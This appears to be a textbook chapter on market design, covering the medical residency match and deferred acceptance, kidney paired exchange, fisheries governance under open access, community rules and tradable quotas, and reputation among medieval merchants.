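In a spectrum auction, bids show who values a licence most, and payments compensate anyone who gives something up. A designer can't use money this way where the law bans payment, as it does for kidneys in almost every country, or where participants don't want bidding to settle the matter. American hospitals, for instance, fix a new doctor's salary as part of the job description and don't negotiate it with each applicant. The designer can still ask people to rank their options, and can set the order in which they make and answer offers.

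### How the market for new doctors unravelled

Graduates of American medical schools start work in junior hospital posts. In the first half of the twentieth century, a hospital could get ahead of its rivals by making offers a little earlier, and the rivals then did the same. Economists call this unravelling. Alvin Roth, who later shared the Nobel prize in economics for his work on matching, describes it in *A Natural Experiment in the Organization of Entry Level Labor Markets* (1991). By 1944, hospitals were making appointments two full years before the job began.

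In 1945 the medical schools moved the date back, but the trouble reappeared in the days after offers went out. A student with an offer from a third-choice hospital and a place on the waiting list of a second-choice one would delay answering as long as possible. A hospital that waited and was then refused might have lost its next candidates to other hospitals. Some students accepted one job and then broke their word when a better offer came. Hospitals responded by shortening their deadlines. By 1949 they considered even 12 hours too long, and by 1951 most people in the market could see that shorter deadlines would not help.

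A central match replaced the scramble in 1952. Students and hospitals interviewed one another as before, then each sent a ranked list to a clearing house, which matched students to hospitals. Nobody had to take part or accept the result, but about 95% of American medical graduates entered the match and took their assigned jobs, until participation began to fall in the mid-1970s.

### Deferred acceptance, step by step

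Ten years later, and without any connection to the doctors' match, Gale and Shapley (1962) published a procedure for problems of this kind in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*. They called it deferred acceptance. Suppose that three doctors and three hospitals, each with one post, have these preferences:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | City | Lake | Hill |
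| **Ben** | Lake | City | Hill |
| **Cara** | City | Lake | Hill |
| **City** | Ben | Ana | Cara |
| **Lake** | Ana | Ben | Cara |
| **Hill** | Ana | Ben | Cara |

In the version where doctors apply, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Each doctor applies to their first choice. Ana and Cara apply to City, which keeps Ana's application and rejects Cara. Ben applies to Lake, which keeps his application.
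2. Cara applies to Lake, which prefers Ben and rejects her.
3. Cara applies to Hill, which has no other applicant. No doctor is now without a place, so each hospital accepts the doctor whose application it holds.

No hospital commits to a doctor until the last step. Lake could have dropped Ben in the second round if a doctor it preferred had applied, and Ben would then have applied to City. The procedure must end, because no doctor applies to the same hospital twice.

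The result is a stable match, which means that nobody has a partner they consider unacceptable, and no doctor and hospital would both rather have each other than the partners they got. Cara would prefer City or Lake to Hill, but City prefers Ana to her and Lake prefers Ben. The same reasoning works for any set of preferences. A doctor who would rather be at another hospital has already applied there, and that hospital turned the doctor away for someone it ranked higher. Since then, the hospital can only have replaced that person with someone it prefers.

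Stability matters because students and hospitals can contact one another directly. If a student and a hospital prefer each other to their assigned partners, they can arrange a switch themselves, and the partners they abandon must then look for new ones. Roth showed in 1984 that the rules of the 1952 match also produced stable results, which its designers had not proved, and he offered this stability as the reason for the match's success. The decline in the 1970s fits this explanation. Growing numbers of married couples wanted two jobs in the same area, but the procedure for placing couples often gave unstable results, and many found jobs outside the match.

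### Who can gain by lying

When doctors apply, honesty is a dominant strategy for them. Trying a long shot first doesn't hurt a doctor's chances elsewhere, because hospitals treat late applications the same as early ones. Cara's chance at Lake was no lower because she applied to City first.

A less obvious danger is that a doctor's application to City might push out a rival, who then takes a place at Lake that the doctor later needs. Lester Dubins and David Freedman, and separately Roth, proved in the early 1980s that this can't harm the doctor. Suppose the rival, on reaching Lake, displaces someone who then goes to City and displaces the doctor. If the doctor had gone straight to Lake, the doctor would at best have displaced that same person, who would have gone to City, pushed out the rival and sent the rival to Lake anyway. In general, any hospital that turns a doctor away under an honest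 list would do so under every other list. The other participants' lists therefore determine which hospitals a doctor can get, and an honest list secures the best of them.

Hospitals have no such assurance. If City falsely ranks Cara above Ana, it keeps Cara in the first round and rejects Ana, who applies to Lake. Lake prefers Ana to Ben, so it rejects Ben, who applies to City. City then drops Cara for Ben. Cara ends up at Hill, as she would have if City had ranked honestly, but City gets Ben, its true first choice, instead of Ana.

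If hospitals made the offers instead, City would get Ben and Lake would get Ana without any lying. That match is also stable, but Ana and Ben each get their second choice. A market can have several stable matches, and the side that makes the proposals gets the one it likes best. Roth proved in 1982 that no stable procedure can make honesty a dominant strategy for both sides. The American match at first used rules that favoured hospitals, but since 1998 applicants have made the proposals.

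City had to know a great deal about the others' preferences for its lie to work. If Ben had preferred Hill to City, the same lie would have left City with Cara, its last choice. In *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*, Roth and Peranson found that the opportunities for such manipulation in a market of about 20,000 jobs were "surprisingly small". They attribute this to each applicant interviewing for only a small fraction of the jobs, which leaves few alternative stable matches to aim for.

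### Seven British schemes

The American record alone can't show that stability was responsible, since any central match might have ended the scramble. In Britain before the mid-1960s, medical students arranged their first posts privately with consultants, the senior doctors who supervised them, and the dates gradually moved earlier, as they had in America. Regions of the National Health Service then introduced central matches with different rules, which made a comparison possible. Roth obtained exact descriptions of seven of these matches and checked which were still in use in 1991.

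| Scheme | How it made matches | Always stable? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, 1966 | Lowest product of the two rankings first | No | Abandoned about 1981, after two restarts |
| Newcastle, 1967 | Lowest product of the two rankings first | No | Abandoned in 1981 |
| Edinburgh, 1967 | Consultants' first choices first | No | Replaced in 1969 |
| Edinburgh, 1969 | Deferred acceptance | Yes | Still in use |
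| Cardiff, about 1971 | Deferred acceptance | Nearly | Still in use |
| London Hospital, 1973 | Highest total of points | No | Still in use |
| Cambridge, 1978 | Highest total of points | No | Still in use |

Cardiff's exceptions arose from a rule, later dropped, that limited each student to one post at a teaching hospital.

The Newcastle rule shows how an unstable scheme could fail. It multiplied the student's ranking of the consultant by the consultant's ranking of the student and made the matches with the lowest products first. A student and a consultant who ranked each other third had a product of 9. If another student ranked that consultant first and the consultant ranked him or her sixth, their product was 6, so they were matched first. In one of Roth's examples, a student and a consultant who rank each other third both end up with their sixth choice.

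They could have avoided this by agreeing beforehand to rank each other first, because the scheme always matched pairs with a score of 1. Each private deal made honest ranking riskier for everyone else, because their top choices might already be taken. Newcastle's postgraduate dean told Roth that shortly before the scheme ended, students and consultants gave only a first preference in up to 80% of cases. Consultants who kept to the rules often found nobody left to appoint. Unstable schemes failed even in regions where the match was the only way to make an appointment official, because people could obey the formal rules and still make their deals in advance.

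Seven schemes are a small sample, and London Hospital and Cambridge don't fit the pattern. Roth suggests two reasons they survived. Each served the graduates of a single medical school, where people knew one another and thought it "pretty bad form" to refuse a post. Their points systems also did not guarantee that two people who ranked each other first would be matched, so private deals were less reliable. Still, the comparison shows that centralising the match is not enough. A laboratory experiment supports Roth's account of the other schemes. In it, participants gradually went back to matching later once organisers introduced a successful matching procedure.

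### Applicants who misreport anyway

In Newcastle, giving a false ranking was often sensible, but people also do it when it can't help them. Alex Rees-Jones and Samuel Skowronek recruited 1,714 American medical students who had just been through the real match and gave them a similar task with money at stake. Honest ranking was the best strategy, yet 23% misreported their preferences. The students had much less at stake than in the real match, so the experiment may overstate how often people make this mistake in practice.

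Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer found the same behaviour in a real market, Israel's match for graduate places in psychology. Some programmes offered places both with and without a scholarship, and applicants ranked the two separately. The scholarship had no conditions and the programmes never saw the rankings, but applicants often ranked the unfunded place above the funded one. This is hard to explain as a true preference. Many may have believed that asking for less would improve their chances of admission, as it would under some other rules.

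Such errors can cost an applicant a better place. They also weaken the case for stability, because a clearing house can only produce a match that is stable for the lists it receives. In Li's experiment, people made fewer of these errors when they simply picked a prize on their turn, so part of the problem may be how a procedure looks to its users. Researchers have since tested the same algorithms with AI agents as applicants.

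### Exchanging kidneys

Surgeons in the United States performed 27,573 kidney transplants in 2025, 6,521 of them with kidneys from living donors, according to UNOS's *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip* (2026). Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026) reports that about 94,000 people are waiting for a kidney at any time. The economists Gary Becker and Julio Elías have argued that paying living donors could eliminate the waiting list. Most bioethicists object to such payments, and federal law forbids them.

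Many patients have a relative or friend who would give them a kidney but is not compatible, sometimes because of blood type. A type O kidney suits a patient of any blood type, but type O patients can accept only type O kidneys. A patient's antibodies may attack a donor's tissue even when the blood types are compatible. If one patient has type A blood and a type B donor, and another has type B blood and a type A donor, the two patients can swap donors. American law explicitly allows this.

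Roth, Sonmez and Unver (2004), in *Kidney exchange*, adapted a method for trading houses, called top trading cycles, to arrange swaps among many pairs. Each patient points to the available kidney they most want, and an arrow runs from each kidney to the patient whose donor is offering it. Following the arrows eventually leads to a loop. Everyone in the loop receives the kidney they pointed to and leaves, and the remaining patients point again. A patient can't gain by lying. They could have received a kidney that left in an earlier loop only if someone in that loop had wanted the kidney offered by the patient's donor, and the patient's report can't change what others want.

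In practice, long loops were too hard to organise. A donor could back out after their partner had received a kidney, and nobody could force them to go through with the operation, so surgeons carry out all the operations in a loop at the same time. Even a loop of three pairs requires six simultaneous operations. The early programmes therefore began with swaps between two pairs, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Kidney Exchange*.

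Chains later eased the problem. A donor with no particular patient in mind gives a kidney to the patient in one pair, whose donor gives to the patient in the next pair, and so on. These operations can take place on different days, because each pair receives a kidney before giving one. If a donor backs out, the next pair doesn't get the kidney it expected but still has its own donor to trade with. *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2019) reports that chains produce about 90% of the transplants at the largest American platform and that donors rarely back out.

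### Why hospitals keep the easy matches

A patient's hospital usually decides whether to submit them to a national kidney exchange or look for a swap among its own patients. Ashlagi and Roth (2014), in *Free riding and participation in large scale, multi-hospital kidney exchange*, note that some hospitals enrol only the patient-donor pairs they find hard to match. This can be the best choice for a hospital's own patients.

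This is because pairs differ greatly in how many transplants they add to a large pool. The table shows the number of extra transplants each kind of pair allows in a simplified model with only blood types O and A.

| Patient's blood type | Donor's blood type | Extra transplants |
|---|---|---|
| A | O | 2 |
| A | A | 1 |
| O | O | 1 |
| O | A | 0 |

Pairs with an O patient and an A donor are plentiful, and most of them wait. A pair with an A patient and an O donor, usually in the pool because the patient has antibodies against the donor's kidney, can exchange kidneys with one of them, which makes two transplants possible. Another pair with an O patient and an A donor only makes the queue longer.

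A hospital with two of the valuable pairs can swap their kidneys internally and be sure of two transplants. If it submits both pairs to the platform, each of its patients has about an 80% chance of a match, so it can expect only 1.6 transplants for them. Yet on the platform, those pairs could produce four transplants in the simplified model and almost three in a more realistic one. The platform gives the hospital a chance of a match for its own patients but no credit for the other patients its donors would help.

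Agarwal and colleagues found this pattern in records of American transplants from 2008 to 2014. About 62% of exchange transplants took place within a single hospital and outside the three national platforms. In these internal exchanges, 22.8% of type O donors gave to patients who were not type O, compared with 6.5% at the largest platform. Hardly any of these internal matches involved patients whose antibodies made them unusually hard to match, which could have justified giving them a type O kidney.

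These misdirected kidneys alone led to about 250 fewer transplants over the seven years. The full loss is larger, because small pools miss many other matches. The researchers used the largest platform's data and matching rules to model how many transplants pools of different sizes would produce. They estimated that the country was losing between 240 and 500 transplants a year, when exchanges produced about 800. This estimate depends more on the model than the count of misdirected kidneys does.

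### Credit for what a hospital contributes

The proposed remedy is to credit each hospital with the extra transplants that its pairs make possible. The hospital could then use its credits to get kidneys for patients who are hard to match. In the simplified model, the hospital with two valuable pairs would receive four transplants for submitting them, two more than it could arrange alone. The platform can reward hospitals this way because many O patients are waiting for the same few kidneys, and choosing one hospital's patient over another's doesn't reduce the total number of transplants.

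Unlike Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, these credits balance if the pool is so large that doubling it would double the number of transplants. For example, a valuable pair earns two credits and the O patient with an A donor earns none, which matches the two transplants they make together. The largest platform was big enough for this to hold approximately, so Agarwal and colleagues need to adjust the credits only slightly.

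Credits would not bring in every hospital. Only 41% of the hospitals that carried out exchanges used the largest platform, and small hospitals were the least likely to join, although they had the fewest matches they could make internally. Cost is a more plausible explanation for their absence. A transplant is worth about $1.1 million, mostly to the patient and the insurer, but the hospital receives only $100,000 to $160,000 in revenue, which must cover the surgery. The platform charged about $10,000 a year and $4,000 per transplant, and required extra testing and paperwork. The researchers therefore recommend that insurers reimburse these costs or that the government require hospitals to take part. They found room for two or three national platforms of efficient size, so a requirement need not create a monopoly.

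Platforms have tried weaker incentives. The national transplant network changed the points its matching software gives to different pairs, partly to avoid using up easy-to-match pairs too quickly. Booker, Leishman and colleagues (2021), in *An Early Look at the OPTN Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program*, found no statistically significant effect at first. Exchange has still grown, and it accounted for 23.4% (about 1,500) of the 6,419 transplants from living donors in 2024, according to Lentine, Smith and colleagues in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*. We can't tell from this growth how many matches hospitals still miss by keeping pairs to themselves.

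Elsewhere the law has been the first obstacle, but legalising exchange is not enough. Hungary legalised kidney exchange in 2014, but surgeons performed the first one only in January 2026, after the country had set up a national pool. In March 2026 Germany's parliament voted to allow exchanges, as Roth reports in *Germany legalizes kidney exchange* (2026). He expects the new law to exclude pairs who are already compatible but might find a better match by trading. Many patients with blood type A and donors with type O are in that position, and these pairs could help the most people still waiting.

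## Fisheries: open access, community rules and tradable quotas

Like a hospital that swaps kidneys only among its own patients, a fishing boat doesn't bear the losses it causes others. Every fish it catches is one that other boats can't, and on the open sea it pays nothing for that. Fish, like forests and groundwater, are a common-pool resource, meaning that each person's use leaves less for everyone else and that it is hard to keep people out. Fisheries are useful for comparing rules because they have operated under three very different sets: open access, rules that the fishers make themselves, and tradable rights to a share of the catch.

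### A fishery open to anyone

In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) argued that overfishing is a sign that the sea's resources yield no economic rent, which is income beyond the cost of using a resource. In a simple version of Gordon's model, a boat costs 20 a season to run and, with *n* boats at sea, each catches fish worth 100 − *n*. Each boat then makes a profit of 80 − *n*.

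| Boats | Catch per boat | Profit per boat | Total catch | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 60 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 2,400 | 1,600 |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| 80 | 20 | 0 | 1,600 | 0 |

Boats keep joining the fishery as long as there is a profit to be made, so the fleet grows to 80 and nobody earns more than their costs. Those 80 boats catch no more fish than 20 would. Total profit would be highest with 40 boats, at 1,600.

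Each owner counts only their own boat's profit. A 41st boat would make 39 but take 1 from each of the other 40 boats, so total profit would fall by 1. A fee of 40 a season, equal to the external cost the boat imposes on the others, makes each owner take that loss into account. Profit per boat becomes 40 − *n*, and entry stops at 40 boats.

The fee has to equal the external cost at the best fleet size, not the current one. With 80 boats at sea, each costs the others a combined 79, but a fee of 79 would drive out all but one boat. The regulator therefore has to know how catches would change in a fleet that doesn't yet exist.

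Fishers have little reason to welcome the fee, since the 40 boats that remain pay 1,600 to the treasury and still make no profit. Suppose instead that the government issues 40 boat permits and gives half a permit to each of the 80 owners. A full permit is worth 40, so half the owners sell their half-permits for 20 each and leave. The others each pay 20 for a second half-permit and make 40 at sea, so they are also 20 better off. The fleet is the same size as under the fee, but the fishers keep the 1,600.

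### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

The best-known account of the problem is *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968), which imagines a cattle pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal gets everything it sells for but bears only a small part of the damage from overgrazing, so everyone keeps adding animals. Hardin thought that war, poaching and disease could hold numbers down for centuries, but that ruin would follow once society became stable. His remedies were private ownership or coercion that most people had agreed to.

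Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out that William Forster Lloyd had made Hardin's argument in lectures in the 1830s, as Hardin acknowledged, and that economists usually credit it to Gordon and Anthony Scott, whom Hardin didn't mention. Karpoff (2021) considers Hardin's version flawed. Hardin blamed free choice in a world of limited capacity, which led him towards coercion, whereas the earlier economists had looked to property rights.

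The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom raised a different objection in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009). She argued that theorists had treated the users of a shared resource like the suspects in the prisoner's dilemma, a game with the same structure as the example of the two polluting firms on the river. The police keep the suspects apart so that they can't make a deal, but fishers and herders can talk to one another and change the rules. Hardin also imagined a pasture that belonged to nobody, whereas many real pastures and fishing grounds belong to a community that keeps outsiders away.

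### Taking turns at Alanya

Alanya, on Turkey's southern coast, had about 100 fishermen in the late 1970s. SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery* (2025) describes how they had crowded the best sites since the 1960s and set their nets so close together that they blocked fish from reaching each other's. They worked out a system over about 15 years.

1. Each September, they met in a coffee house and listed everyone who wanted to fish and all the named sites, which were far enough apart that the nets didn't interfere.
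2. They drew lots for starting sites.
3. Every day until January, each boat moved one site to the east. When the fish reversed their migration in January, the boats began moving west.

In 1983 there were 37 boats and 34 sites, so three boats sat out each day and joined the rotation in turn. Every boat fished the best sites on some days, and nobody had to estimate what a site was worth.

The fishermen left a signed copy of the agreement with the mayor and the local police, but it was not legally binding. They enforced it themselves through social pressure, exclusion from later lotteries and occasional threats of violence. The rotation also made cheating easy to detect, because anyone who took a good site out of turn would usually meet the fisherman assigned to it, who had every reason to object. Kaivanto (2018) cautions that where sites differ greatly in yield, a lottery needs some further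 feature to be self-enforcing. The daily move may be one, because a fisherman with a poor site today could lose his coming turns at better sites by cheating.

The system dealt with quarrels over space better than with overfishing. It set no limit on the total catch. Only about half the fishermen belonged to the cooperative that oversaw it, and the cooperative had no legal power to keep newcomers out. SES Library found no later data on how well the system has worked.

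Ostrom's colleagues found similar arrangements beyond Alanya. They examined published studies of 44 groups of inshore fishers and found that 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how. Researchers had chosen to write about these groups, so the figure can't show how common such rules are. Ostrom also studied failures, including fisheries in Sri Lanka, Nova Scotia and elsewhere in Turkey (Acheson 2011).

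### Ostrom's design principles

Ostrom first tried to find the particular rules that successful communities had in common. The rules varied too much from place to place, so in 1990 she proposed eight broader "design principles". In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) tested the principles against 91 later studies, from which they drew 77 detailed cases. They split three of the principles in two. The table shows how often each principle was present in cases where a community managed its resource successfully and where it failed.

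| Principle | Present in successes | Present in failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| 1b. The resource has clear boundaries | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| 2a. The rules suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 2b. Users benefit in proportion to what they put in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most users can help to change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
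| 4a. Monitors check the users and the resource | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| 4b. The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| 5. Penalties depend on how serious the offence is | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes cheaply and locally | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| 7. The government lets users make their own rules | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| 8. Governance is organised in layers, from local to regional | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

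Every condition was more common among the successes, though for the last one the difference could more easily be due to chance. The most striking result is that failed communities often had monitors, but the monitors were users or answerable to users in only one of nine failures. Two forests in Nepal show why this might matter. In one, villagers paid and supervised the guards. In the other, local authorities paid them, and people were cutting too much timber by the end of the study.

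These are correlations, and the causation may sometimes run the other way. In a study of 95 forests in India, those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once a forest was in trouble. Many of the 77 cases also lacked information on some principles. Cox and colleagues worked at Indiana University, where Ostrom had built her research programme, but they took precautions against bias, such as following the original researchers' judgement when it differed from their own. Studies that never mentioned the principles supported them at least as strongly as studies that set out to test them.

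Critics have mostly attacked the principles for being too rigid. Herders in the Sahel, for example, share overlapping grazing areas and negotiate access as they go, which suits a place where rain is unpredictable. A study of villages in Zimbabwe found that people preferred spending time on reaching a consensus to imposing penalties. Cox and colleagues accept that boundaries can be flexible, and the critics they cite don't recommend open access.

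### Talk and fines in the laboratory

Case studies can't separate the effect of one rule from the effects of everything else in a village. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) therefore tested agreements and penalties in the laboratory, both separately and together.

Eight people each received tokens in every round and divided them between a safe investment, which paid 5 cents a token, and a shared pool. If the group put *X* tokens into the pool, the pool paid out 23*X* − *X*²/4 cents, split in proportion to each person's contribution. Compared with the safe investment, the group gained 18*X* − *X*²/4 cents. This gain is highest at 36 tokens, where it is 324 cents, and falls to zero at 72, which corresponds to Gordon's 80 boats. With only eight players, each bears a noticeable part of the damage, so the Nash equilibrium is slightly below 72 tokens. Each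 player puts in 8 tokens, for a total of 64, and the group gains 128 cents, about 40% of the maximum.

In *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, Ostrom (1998) summarises the results of these experiments. Players had either 10 or 25 tokens a round, and those with 25 could do far more damage.

| Rules | Tokens each | Share of maximum gain | After paying for fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 10 | 37% | – |
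| No communication | 25 | −3% | – |
| Discussion before every round | 10 | Nearly 100% | – |
| Discussion before every round | 25 | 62% | – |
| Fines, no discussion | 25 | 39% | No improvement |
| One discussion, then fines | 25 | 85% | 69% |
| Group discusses and sets its own fines | 25 | 93% | 90% |

Players talked face to face, then made their choices in private and learned only the group's total. Nobody enforced their agreements, yet players with 10 tokens broke them only 19 times in 368 opportunities. Standard theory predicts that such talk will change nothing, since players can break a promise without penalty. When the total came out too high, the group scolded the unknown culprit at the next meeting, and a remark such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough.

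To fine someone, a player had to pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents, and the fine was between 10 and 80 cents. A player who cared only about money would never do this, because most of the benefit goes to others. Players fined each other anyway, and did so too often. Some who had been fined retaliated against those who had taken the least from the pool, suspecting them of imposing the fines. Without an agreement about what counted as cheating, the cost of the fines cancelled out the gains.

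The last row of the table covers only the four of six groups that chose to adopt fines. The two that declined reached 56%, and their members broke agreements 42% of the time. Some of the gap may be due to who was in each group, since people who already trust one another may find it easier to agree on penalties.

Later work confirms the value of talk more clearly than the value of fines. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, found that letting players make agreements helped, but letting them punish one another raised neither cooperation nor yields, with or without agreements. Ostrom's Nobel lecture describes an experiment in ten Colombian villages that depended on local forests. In five villages, people could talk between rounds. In the other five, the organisers announced a limit on harvesting, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection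 and a private penalty. Villagers under the limit took more than those who could talk.

These results complicate the idea that rules leave people's aims alone. The discussions did not change the payoffs, so players gave up money by keeping their word. They must have cared about promises, or about what the seven other people in the room thought of them, before the experiment began. Such motives affect real fishing too. Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt ran a cooperation game with fishers on a Brazilian lake, and those who contributed more to the group also used nets with larger holes, which let young fish escape. Researchers have since had AI agents play similar shared-resource games.

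### How tradable quotas work

Eight people in a room can shame a cheat, and Alanya's fishermen could see one another's nets, but neither shaming nor watching is much use when thousands of boats from different ports pursue the same fish across hundreds of miles of ocean. Governments usually respond by limiting the total catch. This can protect the fish, but it doesn't stop the waste in Gordon's model, because each boat still has to catch its fish before the others do. Owners buy faster boats, the fleet reaches the limit sooner, and the season gets shorter.

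An individual transferable quota removes the reason to race. Scientists recommend a total catch for the year, the government sets it, and each quota holder may land a fixed percentage. If the total is 50 million pounds, a holder with 0.1% may catch 50,000 pounds at any time in the season, or sell or lease the right to someone else. Owners with high costs gain by selling to owners with low costs. An owner who uses the quota gives up the money it would have sold for, so the price adds to the cost of fishing, much as the fee of 40 did.

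A quota is a weaker property right than ownership of a field. It covers a share of the catch, not the fish in the water, and its holder can't personally keep anyone else away. In New Zealand, which introduced quotas across its main fisheries in 1986, holders own them permanently and can borrow against them. In American law, a quota is a permit that the government can revoke without compensation.

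The value of a fishing quota depends on officials counting the catch. Halibut boats in Alaska must give notice before landing and sell to registered buyers, and each landing counts against the holder's quota. A holder who goes over by up to 10% loses the excess from next year's quota, while a larger excess can lead to prosecution.

### Alaska halibut before and after 1995

By the early 1990s, Alaska's halibut boats were catching most of the year's limit in two or three openings of about 24 hours each. Crews went out in bad weather because they might not get another chance. They set more lines than they could haul in, and the abandoned gear went on killing fish. Processors received a year's supply within days and had to freeze most of it.

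Quotas began in 1995, and the season immediately lengthened to about eight months. Boats could wait out storms and sell fresh fish at a higher price. The number of boats landing halibut fell from about 3,450 in 1994 to about 2,060 in 1995 and was below 1,500 a decade later. Gordon's model predicts this change when boats no longer have to race.

The quotas did not guarantee plentiful fish. From the late 1990s the stock declined for more than a decade as halibut grew more slowly and fewer young fish survived to a catchable size, and managers had to cut the total catch sharply. The halibut catch was already strictly limited before 1995, so this case is better evidence of how quotas affect the cost of fishing than of how they affect the survival of fish.

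### Do quotas prevent collapse?

In 2008 Christopher Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham compared 11,135 fisheries around the world over the years 1950 to 2003. Of these, 121 had adopted tradable quotas or similar shares. They counted a fishery as collapsed when its catch fell below 10% of its previous record. By 2003, fisheries with quotas were about half as likely to have collapsed as the rest. They estimated that if every fishery had adopted quotas in 1970, about 9% would have collapsed by 2003 instead of 27%.

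Governments may have introduced quotas where fisheries were already healthy or well run. Costello and his colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing similar species and regions and by following the same fisheries over time, but they could not observe everything that made a government choose quotas. Catch is also a poor measure of the number of fish in the sea, since it falls when managers tighten a limit to let a stock recover. Finally, a fishery with quotas nearly always has a scientific limit on its total catch, which many of the others lacked, so the comparison can't separate the effect of tradable shares from that of an enforced limit.

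Studies with better data found smaller effects on fish populations. Cindy Chu examined 20 stocks in 2009 and found that 12 had grown after quotas began, while eight had continued to decline. In 2010 Timothy Essington compared North American fisheries and found that shares made catches and fish populations steadier from year to year but had little effect on their average levels. The evidence that shares reduce the race to fish is stronger. In 2017 Anna Birkenbach, David Kaczan and Martin Smith matched 39 American fisheries that had adopted shares with similar ones that had not, and found that shares generally spread the catch over a longer season.

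It seems likely that the limit on the total catch provides most of the protection for the fish, and that tradable shares mainly stop the fleet from wasting money. Shares may still help protect the fish indirectly, because a quota is worth more when the stock is healthy, which gives its holder a reason to support a cautious limit.

### Who owns the quota

Tradable quotas are partly meant to shrink the fleet, but the people who leave it are not always the ones who are paid. An owner who sells a quota gets its price, while the crew and the local fish plant get nothing. A few companies can also accumulate quotas and lease them to working fishers at high rents.

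Alaska's halibut rules limit how much quota anyone can hold and reserve some of the catch for villages in western Alaska. Most new buyers must have worked as crew and must be on board when their quota is fished. These protections also block some worthwhile trades. In 2015 Kailin Kroetz, James Sanchirico and Daniel Lew estimated that the restrictions on trading reduced the halibut fishery's rent by 25%. Whether that is too much depends on how highly people value small boats and fishing villages, and a model of efficiency can't determine that.

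Quotas also give crews a reason to throw fish away. Suppose that large fish sell for 5 a kilo and small ones for 2, and that leasing quota costs 3 a kilo. Landing a kilo of small fish earns 2 but uses up quota worth 3, so the crew does better to throw it back, usually dead. New Zealand lets fishers land fish for which they have no quota if they pay a charge per kilo. In this example, a charge below 2 would make it profitable to land small fish without quota, and a charge above 2 would make it cheaper to dump them at sea. With many species and changing prices, officials can easily set the wrong charge. Canada has relied more on direct observation, and since 1996 it has required observers on nearly all groundfish trawlers off British Columbia. Marketable fish that these crews discard still count against their quotas. This works well but is expensive for small boats, some of which now carry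 cameras instead.

The most bitter disputes are about who gets the quotas at the start. The Coase theorem suggests that trade should move quotas to the most efficient boats whoever receives them first, but the first owners keep the money from selling them. Most governments have given quotas away according to past catches. In Alaska, halibut quotas went to people who had owned or leased boats that landed halibut between 1988 and 1990, in proportion to their catches in their best five years from 1984 to 1990. Hired crew received none. In New Zealand, Māori objected that the government was giving away fish to which they already had treaty rights. A 1992 settlement gave them a large amount of quota and half of the country's biggest fishing company.

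The usual defence of free allocation is that fishers would otherwise block the change. In Gordon's model, each owner gains 20 from a free half-permit and nothing from a fee. This is a good reason to give existing fishers something, but it does not show that they should get all the rent for ever. Two Icelandic fishermen convicted of fishing without a quota challenged the country's quota system before the United Nations Human Rights Committee. In 2007 the committee found that Iceland had discriminated against them by letting the original recipients keep quotas permanently, even when they sold or leased them instead of fishing. Iceland kept the system, but it now charges quota holders a fee based on the industry's profits, which returns part of the rent to the public.

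## Medieval merchants: keeping contracts between strangers

A fishing quota works because officials count what each boat lands, but a merchant in eleventh-century Egypt who sent flax to Sicily had no official there to check what happened to it. Unless goods and payment change hands at the same moment, one side has to go first, and the other can then keep both. If the first side expects this, it won't trade, and both sides lose a deal that would have benefited them.

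A contract deters cheating when a court can enforce it against whoever breaks it. Medieval merchants traded over long distances before courts could reliably do this, and scholars disagree about what kept them honest.

### What a good name is worth

Suppose an honest deal earns a merchant 10 coins each season. Cheating earns 30 coins once, after which nobody will trade with that merchant again. Suppose the merchant values a coin next season at a fraction *d* of a coin today. Staying honest is then worth 10 + 10*d* + 10*d*² and so on, which adds up to 10/(1 − *d*). This is at least the 30 coins from cheating when *d* is at least 2/3.

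| Value of next season's income (*d*) | Worth of staying honest | Worth of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 30 |
| 2/3 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 30 |

The fraction covers risk as well as impatience. A merchant with a *d* of 0.9 who also has a 30% chance of dying or retiring before next season should use 0.63 (0.9 × 0.7), which is too low to make honesty more profitable than cheating. A known final season is worse. The merchant will cheat in it, so nobody will trade then. The season before it becomes the last one that matters, and the same reasoning rules out trade in that season too.

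The calculation assumes that one act of cheating ends all of a merchant's trade. If the merchant deals with ten partners in turn and only the victim reacts, cheating brings an extra 20 now and costs 10 every tenth season. Honesty then pays only if *d*¹⁰ is at least 2/3, which means *d* must be at least about 0.96. If the other nine partners hear about the cheating before the next deal and also stop trading with the merchant, *d* again needs to be only 2/3. News of cheating can therefore replace repeated dealings with the same person. Milgrom, North and Weingast proved a general version of this result in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (1990). In their version, traders who may never meet again stay honest because each knows how the other behaved last time.

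News of cheating has to spread quickly. If a cheat can complete three dishonest deals before anyone refuses to trade with them, *d* must be at least 0.87.

### The Maghribi traders

The best-known historical example is the Maghribis, Jewish merchants from North Africa and Sicily who traded across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Their letters survived in the Cairo Geniza, a synagogue storeroom for discarded writings. A merchant in Fustat (Old Cairo) could avoid a long voyage by having an agent in Palermo sell his goods, but the agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference.

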